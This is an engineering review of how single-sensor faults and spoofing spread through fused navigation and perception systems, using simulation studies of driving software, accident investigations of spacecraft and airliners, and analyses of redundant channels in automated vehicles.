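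Zhang, Cheng and colleagues suggest a simpler check that compares Apollo's LiDAR and GPS positions directly. They expect it to work better than monitoring the filter's internal state, which may miss a gradual attack, but they did not measure either defence. Shen, Luo and colleagues tested LD3 on a full-size research vehicle. The attacked vehicle stopped near the centre of its lane when LD3 was running, but without LD3 it crossed the lane boundary and the researchers had to stop it by hand.

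## Fault injection in complete driving systems

Premise 5 is that planning and control act on a corrupted estimate. This matters because a wrong position or a missed object does harm only if it changes how the vehicle steers, brakes or accelerates.

### How fault injection works

In fault injection, engineers deliberately corrupt part of a working system and record what happens. For a self-driving car, they usually connect the driving software to a simulator, which generates the sensor data and moves a simulated car according to the software's commands. They run a route without faults, then repeat it with one sensor or variable corrupted at a chosen moment, and count collisions, lane departures and failures to arrive.

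Many faults never affect how the vehicle drives because a later stage corrects for the error. Engineers call this masking. For example, a filter may reject a bad reading, or a tracker may keep tracking an object that the detector missed for one frame.

The point of injection determines which stages can mask the fault. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, bypassed the sensors and fusion by altering the description of the surroundings that the control software receives. They simulated a car crossing a junction without traffic signals, 9,661 times with such errors and 8,695 times without. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and angular drift all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not significantly raise those odds. Even an error that reaches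 the control software may therefore do no harm if the car has enough space around it.

### Muted and noisy sensors in Autoware

*Simulating the effects of sensor failures on autonomous vehicles* (Matos, 2025) connected Autoware, an open-source driving system, to the CARLA driving simulator. Autoware is loosely coupled because it first finds the car's position by matching LiDAR scans to a map, then combines that position with inertial and GNSS data in a Kalman filter. It also relied on LiDAR to detect obstacles, because Matos left out the camera, which was unreliable in that version.

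Each run had one fault, which began at one of five points on a city route and lasted until the end. Matos either muted the sensor, so that it sent no data, or added severe random noise. The noise was up to 10% of the distance for LiDAR points, up to 50% of the turning rate for the gyroscope, and about 20 metres for GNSS. In 25 earlier runs with only ordinary noise, the car always arrived safely.

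| Sensor | Muted (5 runs) | Severe noise (5 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| GNSS | 5 safe arrivals | 5 safe arrivals |
| Accelerometer | 5 safe arrivals | 5 safe arrivals |
| Inertial orientation | 5 safe arrivals | 5 safe arrivals |
| Gyroscope | 5 safe arrivals | 3 collisions, 1 lane or route departure, 1 timeout |
| LiDAR | 5 collisions | 5 timeouts |

In a timeout, the car failed to arrive within three minutes but hit nothing and stayed on its route. Autoware thus tolerated the fault in 35 of the 50 runs, failed safely in 6 and failed unsafely in 9. Matos confirmed the gyroscope result in 25 further runs with a noisy gyroscope, recording 15 collisions, 6 departures and 4 timeouts.

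The car tolerated GNSS and accelerometer faults because the filter relied mainly on the LiDAR positions, which kept correcting the estimate. Matos warns that GNSS would matter more on open roads, where LiDAR has less to match against the map. Gyroscope noise, however, made the car swerve, because stable steering depends on the turning rate the gyroscope measures. Muting the gyroscope did no harm.

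With LiDAR, by contrast, severe noise made the car stop, but when the data disappeared entirely, the car drove on until it hit a vehicle or pedestrian. Missing data is easy to detect, but the system also has to respond to it to prevent a crash.

The LiDAR collisions were not cascades in the sense of premise 3, because no other sensor in this set-up could detect obstacles, so there was no healthy obstacle data for the fault to corrupt. The gyroscope collisions are closer to a cascade because the LiDAR was still working. However, Matos recorded the car's behaviour, not the filter's innovations. The filter may have rejected good LiDAR positions, or the noisy turning rate may have disturbed the steering without affecting the LiDAR.

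### Why random faults rarely caused a hazard

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested Baidu's Apollo and NVIDIA's DriveAV with much shorter faults. They flipped bits in the graphics processor's calculations or changed the output of a software module, such as the distance to an obstacle or the steering command. They counted a hazard if the car came within 1 metre of the nearest obstacle in its path or strayed 0.8 metres from the lane centre.

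About 5,000 random fault injections over several weeks caused no hazards. In the processor tests, 1.9% of the faults changed the commands for steering, throttle or brakes, but the car stayed safe every time.

Jha and colleagues give three reasons for this masking. The software recalculates its estimates many times a second, so a momentary error has little time to spread. Kalman filters and the controller also smooth out sudden changes. Finally, most driving situations leave some margin for error. For example, a car on an empty road can briefly accelerate by mistake without hitting anything.

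A car's safety margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the distance the car needs to stop. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If a fault adds 1 metre per second to its speed, it needs 44.1 metres. With 60 metres of clear road, the fault reduces the margin from 20 metres to 15.9, and the car is still safe. With 42 metres, the margin falls from 2 metres to −2.1, and the car can no longer stop in time.

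To find such moments, the researchers trained a Bayesian network, a model of how each variable in the system affects the probabilities of others. They used it to predict how a given fault would change the car's motion, then selected the faults expected to turn a positive margin negative. The three Apollo scenarios contained 295,200 combinations of fault type and moment. Simulating every combination in just one scenario would have taken 615 days, but the search identified 561 critical faults in under four hours. When the researchers simulated those faults, 460 caused hazards.

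These 460 faults were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 moments, such as when the software first registered a pedestrian or the car began to brake. This is why random testing found no hazards. The two hazard rates are not directly comparable, though, because the random tests also covered other fault types and scenarios.

The stage at which a fault occurred also mattered. About 15% of the critical faults changed an obstacle's type after fusion, for instance by making it disappear, but the search never selected a fault in the camera's own classification of objects. This is probably because the fusion step could use the other sensors to correct a camera error, while no later stage could correct the fused result. DriveAV coped better than Apollo with missing obstacles and lanes, partly because a separate neural network detects free road space. That network provides the kind of independent result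 that is missing under premise 4.

Longer faults were more dangerous. When the researchers corrupted the throttle command for 30 consecutive frames, DriveAV compensated by braking in one run, but in an Apollo run the car did not have time to stop. Duration also helps explain why Matos found so many more unsafe outcomes, since a permanent fault is present at every vulnerable moment and a one-frame fault has to coincide with one.

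### Crashes in which one sensor was right

A driving system can also crash when no component is broken and one sensor is reporting correctly. *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) looked for such crashes in openpilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. Its camera and radar each report the vehicles ahead, and a set of rules combines the reports to control the throttle and brakes.

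The fusion rules ignore everything ahead when the camera's confidence is 50% or less, unless the car is moving slowly and is close to another vehicle. In one simulation, a cyclist cut in 2.9 metres in front of the car. The radar measured 3.9 metres, but the camera's confidence was too low, so the fusion step reported an empty road and the car hit the cyclist. In another crash, the radar correctly located a car blocking the road, but the fusion step ignored it because the camera's confidence was 49.9%.

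The researchers found these cases with a search that varied the traffic, weather and lighting. It favoured scenarios in which the car came close to a collision and the fused result was wrong even though at least one sensor was right.

To test whether a fusion mistake had caused a crash or only preceded it, Zhong and colleagues replayed each crash under the same conditions, but for the last 2.5 seconds they replaced the fusion method with an ideal one that always chose the more accurate sensor. If the car no longer crashed, they concluded that fusion had been the cause. They removed random communication delays from the simulation to make the comparison fair. As a check, they reran 100 crashes and 100 safe drives without changing anything, and every outcome was the same.

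The researchers found 182 distinct crashes caused by fusion, 130 under openpilot's own rules and 52 under a Kalman-filter method from the software company MathWorks. The ideal method could not run in a real car because it requires the true positions of other vehicles, so they modified the MathWorks method to account for vehicles moving towards the car's lane. This version avoided 137 of the crashes, 110 that occurred under openpilot's rules and 27 under the original MathWorks method. The researchers designed it after studying these crashes and tested it only on them, so it might cause new crashes elsewhere.

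Both fusion methods are loosely coupled. In the cyclist example, the radar still produced a nearly correct result, as advocates of loose coupling would expect, but the merging step discarded it.

### End-to-end driving with a corrupted sensor

End-to-end models use a neural network to turn sensor data directly into a planned path. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of merging camera and LiDAR features in such a model. They simulated faults such as mud on the lens, a blacked-out image or a blocked sector of the LiDAR scan, and kept each fault active for a whole route. The driving score, out of 100, combines the percentage of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

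| How the model merges features | Camera corrupted | LiDAR corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser: features interact at several stages | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF: less weight for damaged regions | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

A model that used only the corrupted camera scored 18.4. Adding a healthy LiDAR with a fixed equal weight brought no benefit. The score dropped to 14.7, though this may be chance because scores varied by about 6 points between runs. TransFuser, which couples the two sensors more closely, scored more than twice as much, so closer coupling made the car more robust in this comparison.

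VG-SAF improves on TransFuser by estimating the damage to each region of the image and the LiDAR scan. The researchers trained it to do this on simulated faults, so they knew exactly which regions were damaged. The estimate rose to 37 times its normal value when the camera signal was lost but barely changed when the image colours shifted, so the model can still miss a subtle fault. Tao and colleagues give no scores for driving without faults or with one healthy sensor alone, so their results do not show whether any of the models passes the surviving-sensor test from the detector benchmarks.

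Tests on recorded drives can make a model look safer than it is. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports that an end-to-end model's planned paths led to a collision in 0.09% of cases with all its cameras, 0.22% with only the front view, and 1.83% with blank images. A car driving on blank images would almost certainly crash more often than that, but in a recorded drive the car never follows the planned path, so the model's mistakes cannot build up.

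### Tests on a real road

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) corrupted live sensor data in a Volkswagen Passat as it drove at 20 kilometres per hour along a 450-metre street with parked cars. One driving system steered from camera images, and the other used LiDAR to detect obstacles. Neither system fused the two sensors, so the tests show how later stages handle perception errors but not how errors spread between sensors.

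The share of detections lost was a poor predictor of how the car drove. Randomly removing LiDAR points eliminated about a quarter of the detections in recorded data, yet the car completed the route even at the strongest setting. Impulse noise, which disturbs scattered points, left 96% of the detections intact, but the car failed at all three settings. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that some vehicles briefly disappeared from the detections, and they suggest that this stopped the planner from settling on a stable path.

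Detection scores therefore cannot show whether premise 5 is true. Narayanan and colleagues' detector kept most of its score without LiDAR, but whether a car could drive safely with the detector in that state would depend on which objects it missed and for how long.

### How often a fault would lead to a crash

None of these experiments measures how often a real sensor fault would cause a crash. That would require data on how often each type of fault occurs and how long it lasts. Matos chose severe, permanent faults, and the other researchers often searched for the most dangerous cases, so their success rates are not estimates of accident rates.

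The simulations also omit some of the faults that are hardest to filter out. The noise in the Autoware tests averaged zero, and a filter can suppress such noise more easily than a constant bias or a slow drift. A small, persistent error like Lawrence's GPS fault might therefore do more damage in a complete driving system than the noisy GNSS data did in Autoware.

Other omissions make the results look worse than they would be in a well-protected vehicle. Jha and colleagues expected backup systems to handle the 7.35% of faults in their processor tests that crashed or froze the driving software, but they did not simulate the recovery. Matos did not test any added fault detection or mitigation either. A monitor that stopped the car when the LiDAR data disappeared might have prevented all five of those collisions.

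The evidence suggests that brief faults rarely cause a crash, and that whether they do depends heavily on timing. The gyroscope tests showed that persistent wrong data is much more dangerous when it comes from a sensor the controller depends on. These experiments do not show that tight coupling makes either outcome more likely, because Autoware, Apollo and openpilot all fuse finished results, and none of the studies injected the same fault into tightly and loosely coupled versions of one driving system.

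## Accidents and incidents traced to one sensor

Accident investigators work backwards from the outcome to the sensor. In the best-documented cases, one bad input spread through a system, but the sensors were not always tightly coupled.

### A negative altitude above Mars

The European Space Agency (ESA) built the Schiaparelli lander to test a landing on Mars, and it crashed there on 19 October 2016. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports the findings of an independent inquiry.

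The lander had one inertial unit and one radar altimeter. Its software tracked the lander's orientation by adding up the turning rates that the gyroscopes measured. The radar measured the distance to the ground along its beam, and the software used the estimated orientation to convert that distance into an altitude:

altitude = measured distance × cosine of the angle between the beam and the vertical

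The crash followed in six steps:

1. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander briefly swung faster than its gyroscopes could measure.
2. The inertial unit raised a flag to signal this saturation. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, although it was really swinging back and forth. The estimated orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, which meant almost upside down.
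3. The swinging died away. About a minute after the parachute opened, the radar switched on and measured distances correctly. But the cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a true distance of 4 kilometres straight down would become an altitude of −3.9 kilometres.
4. A check comparing the radar with the inertial data failed for more than five seconds. The software then used the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it.
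5. The negative altitude was below the limit for releasing the parachute, so the lander released it. The thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of the planned 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, because the software calculated that the lander had almost no energy left to lose.
6. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at 540 kilometres per hour.

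Neither sensor was broken. Tests after the crash found no fault in that type of inertial unit, and the swinging was real. The engineers expected the saturation flag to last only 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured its duration when they accepted the unit. At 150 degrees per second, a rate seen in simulations before the flight, 15 milliseconds of false turning adds about 2 degrees of error, and it takes just over a second to reach 165 degrees. Tolker-Nielsen reports that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had been as brief as the engineers expected.

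The design was tightly coupled in one important respect, because the software needed the shared orientation estimate to convert the radar's raw distances into altitudes. The inertial error therefore made healthy radar data look wrong, as in premise 3, and left no correct altitude to fall back on, as in premise 4. Unlike in the junction example, the software kept using the healthy sensor, but the wrong orientation turned every correct distance into a false altitude.

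Premise 2 fits less well, because the check did detect the inconsistency. The designers had considered only radar failures, so the software had no response to a wrong orientation. The inquiry recommended simple tests, such as checking that the altitude is not negative and has not dropped from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value within one second. The radar echoes came from the ground, which was also evidence that the lander was not upside down.

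After such an alarm, the lander would still have needed another way to land. The inquiry suggested using the radar to work out how far the lander was tilted from the vertical, which might have made a soft landing possible. This would have coupled the sensors more closely, because the radar already depended on the inertial estimate and would now also have corrected it. A separate, cruder altitude estimate that assumed the lander was hanging straight down could also have worked. The lander was by then swinging by less than 3 degrees, so this estimate would have been wrong by only about 0.1%.

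### Wrong timestamps on a Mars helicopter

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter survived a similar chain of errors on its sixth flight over Mars, on 22 May 2021. Its chief pilot, Håvard Grip, explains the incident in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*.

Ingenuity estimated its motion with an inertial unit and corrected the estimate with a downward-facing camera that took 30 images a second. For each image, the software used the timestamp to predict where rocks and sand ripples should appear. It then used the difference between their predicted and actual places to correct the helicopter's position, velocity and orientation. This is the innovation step of a tightly coupled system, since the software compared individual image features with a shared estimate.

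About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch caused the loss of one image, and every later image arrived with the wrong timestamp. The missing image alone would hardly have mattered, because the camera took 30 a second. But if each timestamp was off by one frame, or a thirtieth of a second, Ingenuity would move 13 centimetres in that time at its speed of 4 metres per second, and a good image would suggest a position error of that size. The size of the false error would change whenever the helicopter changed speed or tilted.

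The controller's reactions to these errors caused more movement. Ingenuity tilted back and forth by more than 20 degrees and its power consumption spiked, but it landed safely within about 5 metres of its target.

Grip credits two design decisions. The engineers had given the controller a large stability margin, so it could tolerate considerable errors, including timing errors, without losing control. They had also programmed the helicopter to ignore the camera during the last part of the descent. In those final moments, the oscillations stopped and the helicopter levelled out. The engineers had done this to keep the motion estimate smooth near the ground, so it was partly luck that it also helped against a camera fault.

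The false corrections entered the shared estimate and affected the controls, as premises 1, 2 and 5 describe. The inertial unit then provided a way around premise 4, although its estimate still contained some error because it started from values the camera had already altered. Stopping further false corrections was enough for a few seconds of descent, but it would have worked less well in the middle of the flight because an inertial estimate drifts without the camera.

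Loose coupling might not have prevented the oscillations. Even if the camera software had first calculated its own velocity estimate, the navigation filter would still have compared that estimate with inertial data from the wrong moment. Checking each timestamp against the image's arrival time would have addressed the fault more directly.

### False angle-of-attack data on Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched down. The dive threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the dive to one of three identical air-data units. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes how false data from that unit reached the controls while the other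 two worked normally.

Each unit supplied a value for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight computers push the nose down. Two minutes before the dive, the first unit began to send brief false values, or spikes, in all its measurements. Many probably arose because its processor put the label of one measurement on the value of another. The unit still marked its air data as valid, which made this a silent fault.

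The flight computers normally used the average of the first two units and compared all three to check for errors. If the first or second unit deviated, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next readings without repeating the check, so a second spike at exactly that moment could get through. The table follows Airbus's simulation of the first dive and adds the median of the three units, assuming the third also read 2.3 degrees.

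| Moment | First unit | Second unit | Value the computers used | Median of three units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spikes | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First spike | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory | 2.3° |
| 1.2 seconds later, during another spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° | 2.3° |

Two protection functions activated at 26 degrees. One moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 4 degrees and the other by 6. For almost two seconds, the captain's attempts to raise the nose had no effect. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later.

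This design was loosely coupled, because each unit computed its own finished values and the flight computers combined them. The healthy units did not start to look faulty, and good values remained available throughout, so premises 3 and 4 were both false. The failure happened in the merging step, as in the simulated openpilot crashes where the radar was correct.

Using the median would have blocked the spikes. Airbus used the median for most other measurements, but averaged the first two angle-of-attack values because of how air flowed around the three sensors' positions. After the accident, Airbus redesigned the calculation.

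The merging step was nevertheless generally very effective, and it filtered out almost all of the spikes on this flight. The same unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006, when false stall warnings continued for 30 minutes with no reported effect on the flight path. The ATSB knew of only one dive caused by this design flaw in more than 28 million flight hours.

The damage was also limited because the two protection functions could not move the elevators much further than they did, and neither would have caused a dive close to the ground. The ATSB considered it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft.

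### Two frozen sensors, and a system that used only one

Even a median fails if two of three sensors are wrong in the same way. The ATSB notes that the A330's computers would also have rejected the correct sensor in that case. Airbus had considered this possibility but judged it extremely improbable that two units would fail simultaneously.

Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, two sensors failed together on an Airbus A320, XL Airways Germany Flight 888T. French investigators found that water had entered two of its three angle-of-attack sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft, then frozen during the flight. Both sensors stuck at nearly the same angle, so the computers rejected the third, which was working. The crew then slowed down at low altitude to test the stall protection. It did not activate, and the aircraft crashed into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people on board. This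 was a common-cause failure, so keeping the sensors' calculations separate would not have helped. Comparing the sensors' readings with a different kind of measurement, such as the aircraft's speed and pitch, might have revealed the problem.

One faulty sensor can also contribute to an accident when a system does not fuse sensor data, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's original MCAS, a control function that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high, used only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. False readings from that sensor repeatedly activated MCAS before the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. Comparing the two sensors could have exposed the error.

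Boeing's revised version compares the two sensors and turns MCAS off if they disagree too much. This comparison cannot identify the faulty sensor, but that is unnecessary because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. Detecting a fault is therefore enough when a system can safely do without the disputed measurement. It would not have been enough for Schiaparelli, which needed an altitude to land.

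### False satellite positions in airliners

Interference with satellite navigation has affected far more aircraft than any of these accidents. Jamming is usually obvious because it drowns out the signals and the receiver loses its position, whereas a spoofed receiver may keep reporting a plausible but false position. In a modern airliner, that position and the satellite time can reach many systems.

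Many aircraft combine the output of the inertial reference system with satellite navigation (GNSS) to produce a hybrid position. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) listed a deviation of this hybrid position among the symptoms of spoofing in its 2024 safety bulletin and again on its current interference page. The hybrid position follows the false signals because it is calculated partly from them. In an open-loop design, the crew or the software could compare the hybrid position with the uncorrected inertial position. EASA does not sort its incidents by design, so its data cannot show which kind of design better limits the effects of spoofing.

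The effects can outlast the interference. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) warns that an aircraft's position or altitude may be misleading later in the flight, such as during the approach, and that crews may lose GNSS for the rest of the flight. The International Air Transport Association's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) studied about 370,000 flights and found that receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases. An airliner flying at 800 kilometres per hour covers 400 kilometres in that time. Such a delay could result from a corrupted shared estimate or from a receiver failing to lock onto the real signals again.

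False satellite time affects even systems that do not estimate position. EASA's 2026 bulletin lists errors in clocks, fuel calculations and flight management computers, as well as lost text messages between pilots and air traffic control. These problems come from using one source for many purposes. An independent clock would remove them, but fusing the position sensors more loosely would not.

The most immediate danger comes from the terrain warning system, which compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a stored map of the ground. False satellite data can make it warn of terrain that is nowhere near the aircraft. EASA (2023) mentioned false "PULL UP" alerts during cruise, and by July 2024 EASA was warning about pilots who had reacted to such alerts. The 2026 bulletin reports that some crews climbed rapidly without coordinating with air traffic control. It adds that terrain alerts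 take priority over traffic alerts, so a crew responding to a false terrain alert may get less warning of another aircraft.

This part of the problem resembles the 737 MAX more than a corrupted Kalman filter, because the warning depends heavily on one source. No mountain on Earth reaches 30,000 feet, so a terrain alert must be false if a working barometric altimeter reads 37,000 feet. Software that checked alerts against the altimeter could suppress false ones during cruise, but not on approach, when the ground is close.

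So far, crews have usually been able to manage the interference. Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, a post for EASA's aviation community, stresses that the aircraft remains fully controllable. Pilots can check their position against radio beacons on the ground or ask air traffic control. But Franklin adds that they may not know at first whether the fault is in their own aircraft or affects the whole area, and that the extra checks increase their workload. EASA does not currently consider the interference an unsafe condition that requires mandatory action, although it says this may change.

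### How common the interference is

IATA's figures come from data that aircraft record automatically, in a programme with more than 300 operators. They show the rate of GPS signal loss doubling in four years:

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

From August 2021 to December 2025, the programme recorded about 1.5 million signal losses in 30.7 million flights. This count is a poor measure of spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may keep reporting a position. IATA is still developing a measure for spoofing.

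EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) quotes this figure from *Aviation Week*, along with an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher, which would be about 300,000. That estimate is too rough to support a precise rate.

The problem remained widespread in late 2026. On 25 November, EASA listed 49 airspace regions affected in the previous 30 days and marked ten of them for spoofing. One of its methods is to look for aircraft whose broadcast positions imply a physically impossible speed. This catches sudden jumps but would miss a false position that moves slowly away from the true one, just as an innovation test misses a slow drift.

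### Faults that never reach an investigator

Accident reports cannot show how often sensor fusion contains a fault, because contained faults seldom lead to an inquiry. Suppose tightly coupled systems have 1,000 faults and contain 990, while loosely coupled systems have 100 and contain 95. Investigators would see ten accidents with tight coupling and five with loose coupling, although the tightly coupled systems let through only 1% of their faults and the loosely coupled ones 5%. To compare the designs, researchers need to know how many faults each had, not just how many led to accidents.

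The same problem hides weaknesses in systems that appear to work. Tolker-Nielsen notes that if Schiaparelli's saturation flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, engineers would probably never have discovered the other causes of the crash. The software's poor response to a failed consistency check would have remained after a successful landing. Ingenuity did not need its full stability margin on its first five flights, so those flights could not show how much protection the margin provided.

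Reporting rules can widen the gap. EASA allows airlines not to report jamming that had no effect on safety, because the volume of reports had become a burden and most added little information. This is a reasonable way to manage the workload, but it leaves out many cases in which the aircraft coped. EASA still wants airlines to report every spoofing event, because those reports keep revealing new effects.

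Automatic records like IATA's counts of lost GPS signals avoid some of this bias because they include uneventful flights. But they can't be used to measure how well fusion contains faults, because they don't include when a filter rejected a measurement, whether that measurement was wrong, or how the sensors were coupled.

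## How deployed systems contain sensor faults

Builders of automated vehicles seldom rely on tight or loose coupling alone. In some vehicles, one system fuses data from all the sensors and drives, while separate channels can overrule it or take over. Drone autopilots similarly run several complete filters. All these designs depend on the channels not failing at the same time.

### How much a second channel helps

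Suppose a car has two channels that can each detect obstacles alone, and each fails on average once in 10,000 hours. The risk of losing both depends on how long a failed channel stays in use. Assume that every trip lasts one hour and that a self-test finds any failure before the next trip. Each channel then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a trip, and if the failures are independent:

probability that both fail = 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

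The car loses both channels once in 100 million hours, 10,000 times less often than it loses either one.

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as the failure of a shared power supply. The car then loses both channels to that cause once in a million hours, which accounts for about 99% of all double failures. The second channel now reduces the risk by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000.

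| Time to discover a failure | Double failures without a shared cause | Double failures with a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Once in 100 million hours | Once in 990,000 hours |
| 100 hours | Once in 1 million hours | Once in about 500,000 hours |

The second row shows the effect of silent faults. A fault that goes unnoticed for 100 hours has far more time to coincide with another.

Independence also appeals to developers because it reduces the testing they need. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a 2017 paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, calculates that directly proving a rate below one dangerous sensing error per billion hours would take more than a billion hours of driving, or 3.3 million cars recorded over a year. Under the one-hour assumption, two independent channels would each need to fail at most once in about 32,000 hours. Mobileye's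 *True Redundancy* accordingly estimates that each channel needs tens of thousands of hours of data.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from BMW's work. A car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Adjusted for the small sample, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1 in 91,000. Demonstrating that directly would take about 100,000 encounters without such a miss.

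But suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, heavy spray blinds two of the sensors. The true risk would be about ten times higher, yet there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 test encounters would include no such spray. The test is therefore too small to check the assumption of independence that was used to justify its size. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis and then model shared causes. They warn, for example, that rain both shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and reduces the grip of the tyres, so late detections tend to coincide with long stopping distances.

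### How independent separate channels are

The best-known test of independence comes from software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random test cases.

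Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, more than one program would have failed on about 126 of the tests. This actually happened on 1,255, and on two of those, eight programs failed. The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

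Adding a second program still reduced failures about 50-fold, although the reduction would have been nearly 2,000-fold if the programs had failed independently. A single program failed on about 700 tests in a million on average, whereas an average pair failed together on about 13. About 2% of one program's failures were shared with any given other program, so the 1% share in the earlier calculation is not especially pessimistic. Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other applications.

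More testing is not an easy solution. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

Neural networks can share weaknesses too. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) concludes that developers cannot assume networks are independent, even when they use different data. Its experiments used handwritten digits viewed from different directions, so they are only indirect evidence about cameras and LiDAR.

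*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. The researchers ran a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector on the nuScenes validation scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last column below is the product of the two detectors' miss rates.

| Distance to object | Camera missed | LiDAR missed | Both missed | Both missed, if independent |
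|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

At every distance, the two detectors missed the same objects more often than would be expected if their misses were independent, and almost twice as often within 10 metres. Small or partly hidden objects are probably hard for both to detect. These are not crash rates, because a car has many chances to detect an object as it approaches, and many of the missed objects would not have been in its path.

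Weather is another shared cause. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) cites findings that fog and rain affect LiDAR and cameras moderately to severely but have negligible effects on radar. Snow, rain or fog obscures the whole camera image in 9 of the K-Radar dataset's 58 recordings, and *RAF* (2026) notes that the LiDAR data in those recordings may also be degraded. *RADE-Net* (2026) reports that LiDAR and camera-LiDAR detectors did best in normal weather but lost much of their accuracy in fog, sleet and snow, while radar-based detectors were less affected. Fog can therefore degrade a camera channel and a LiDAR channel together, and adding radar to the second channel makes it more independent of the first.

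### Separate channels at Mobileye and BMW

Mobileye has one channel for cameras and another for radar and LiDAR. Each builds a complete model of the surroundings, and the company has development cars that drive on either channel alone. Mobileye calls this design late fusion and says early fusion is the industry standard.

The company argues that a car with separate channels can keep driving safely after one fails, whereas a car with low-level fusion must stop immediately. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) similarly argues that a single channel designed to rely on camera, radar and LiDAR together would probably not cope with mud on the front camera. Many older detectors that merge features had this weakness, but MoME and MambaFusion show that training can make such a detector much less dependent on one sensor.

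Mobileye also states that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' probabilities of missing it. Its investor slides add that this holds only if the failures are independent. Neither document gives a measured rate for both channels failing together.

Two channels also leave the problem of what to do when they disagree. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but brakes for the false alarms of both. A majority vote among three channels reduces both kinds of error, but as Mobileye points out, there may be no majority if one system suggests turning left, another turning right and a third going straight on. The company's solution has three parts:

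1. The primary system proposes a path.
2. The guardian checks whether that path is valid.
3. If the guardian rejects it, the car follows the path of a fallback system.

The car fails only if at least two of the three components fail. If each fails independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the probability that at least two fail is at most about 3 in 100 million. The guardian provides the third result needed to isolate a fault, and it only has to check a path, which can be easier than planning one.

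BMW combines both kinds of coupling in its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour while the driver looks away from the road. A comfort channel fuses data from all the sensors and normally controls the car. Three other channels, one using only the camera, one only the LiDAR and one only the radar, each check that the car is keeping a safe distance. If at least two of these three detect a violation, the car switches to a safe fallback path.

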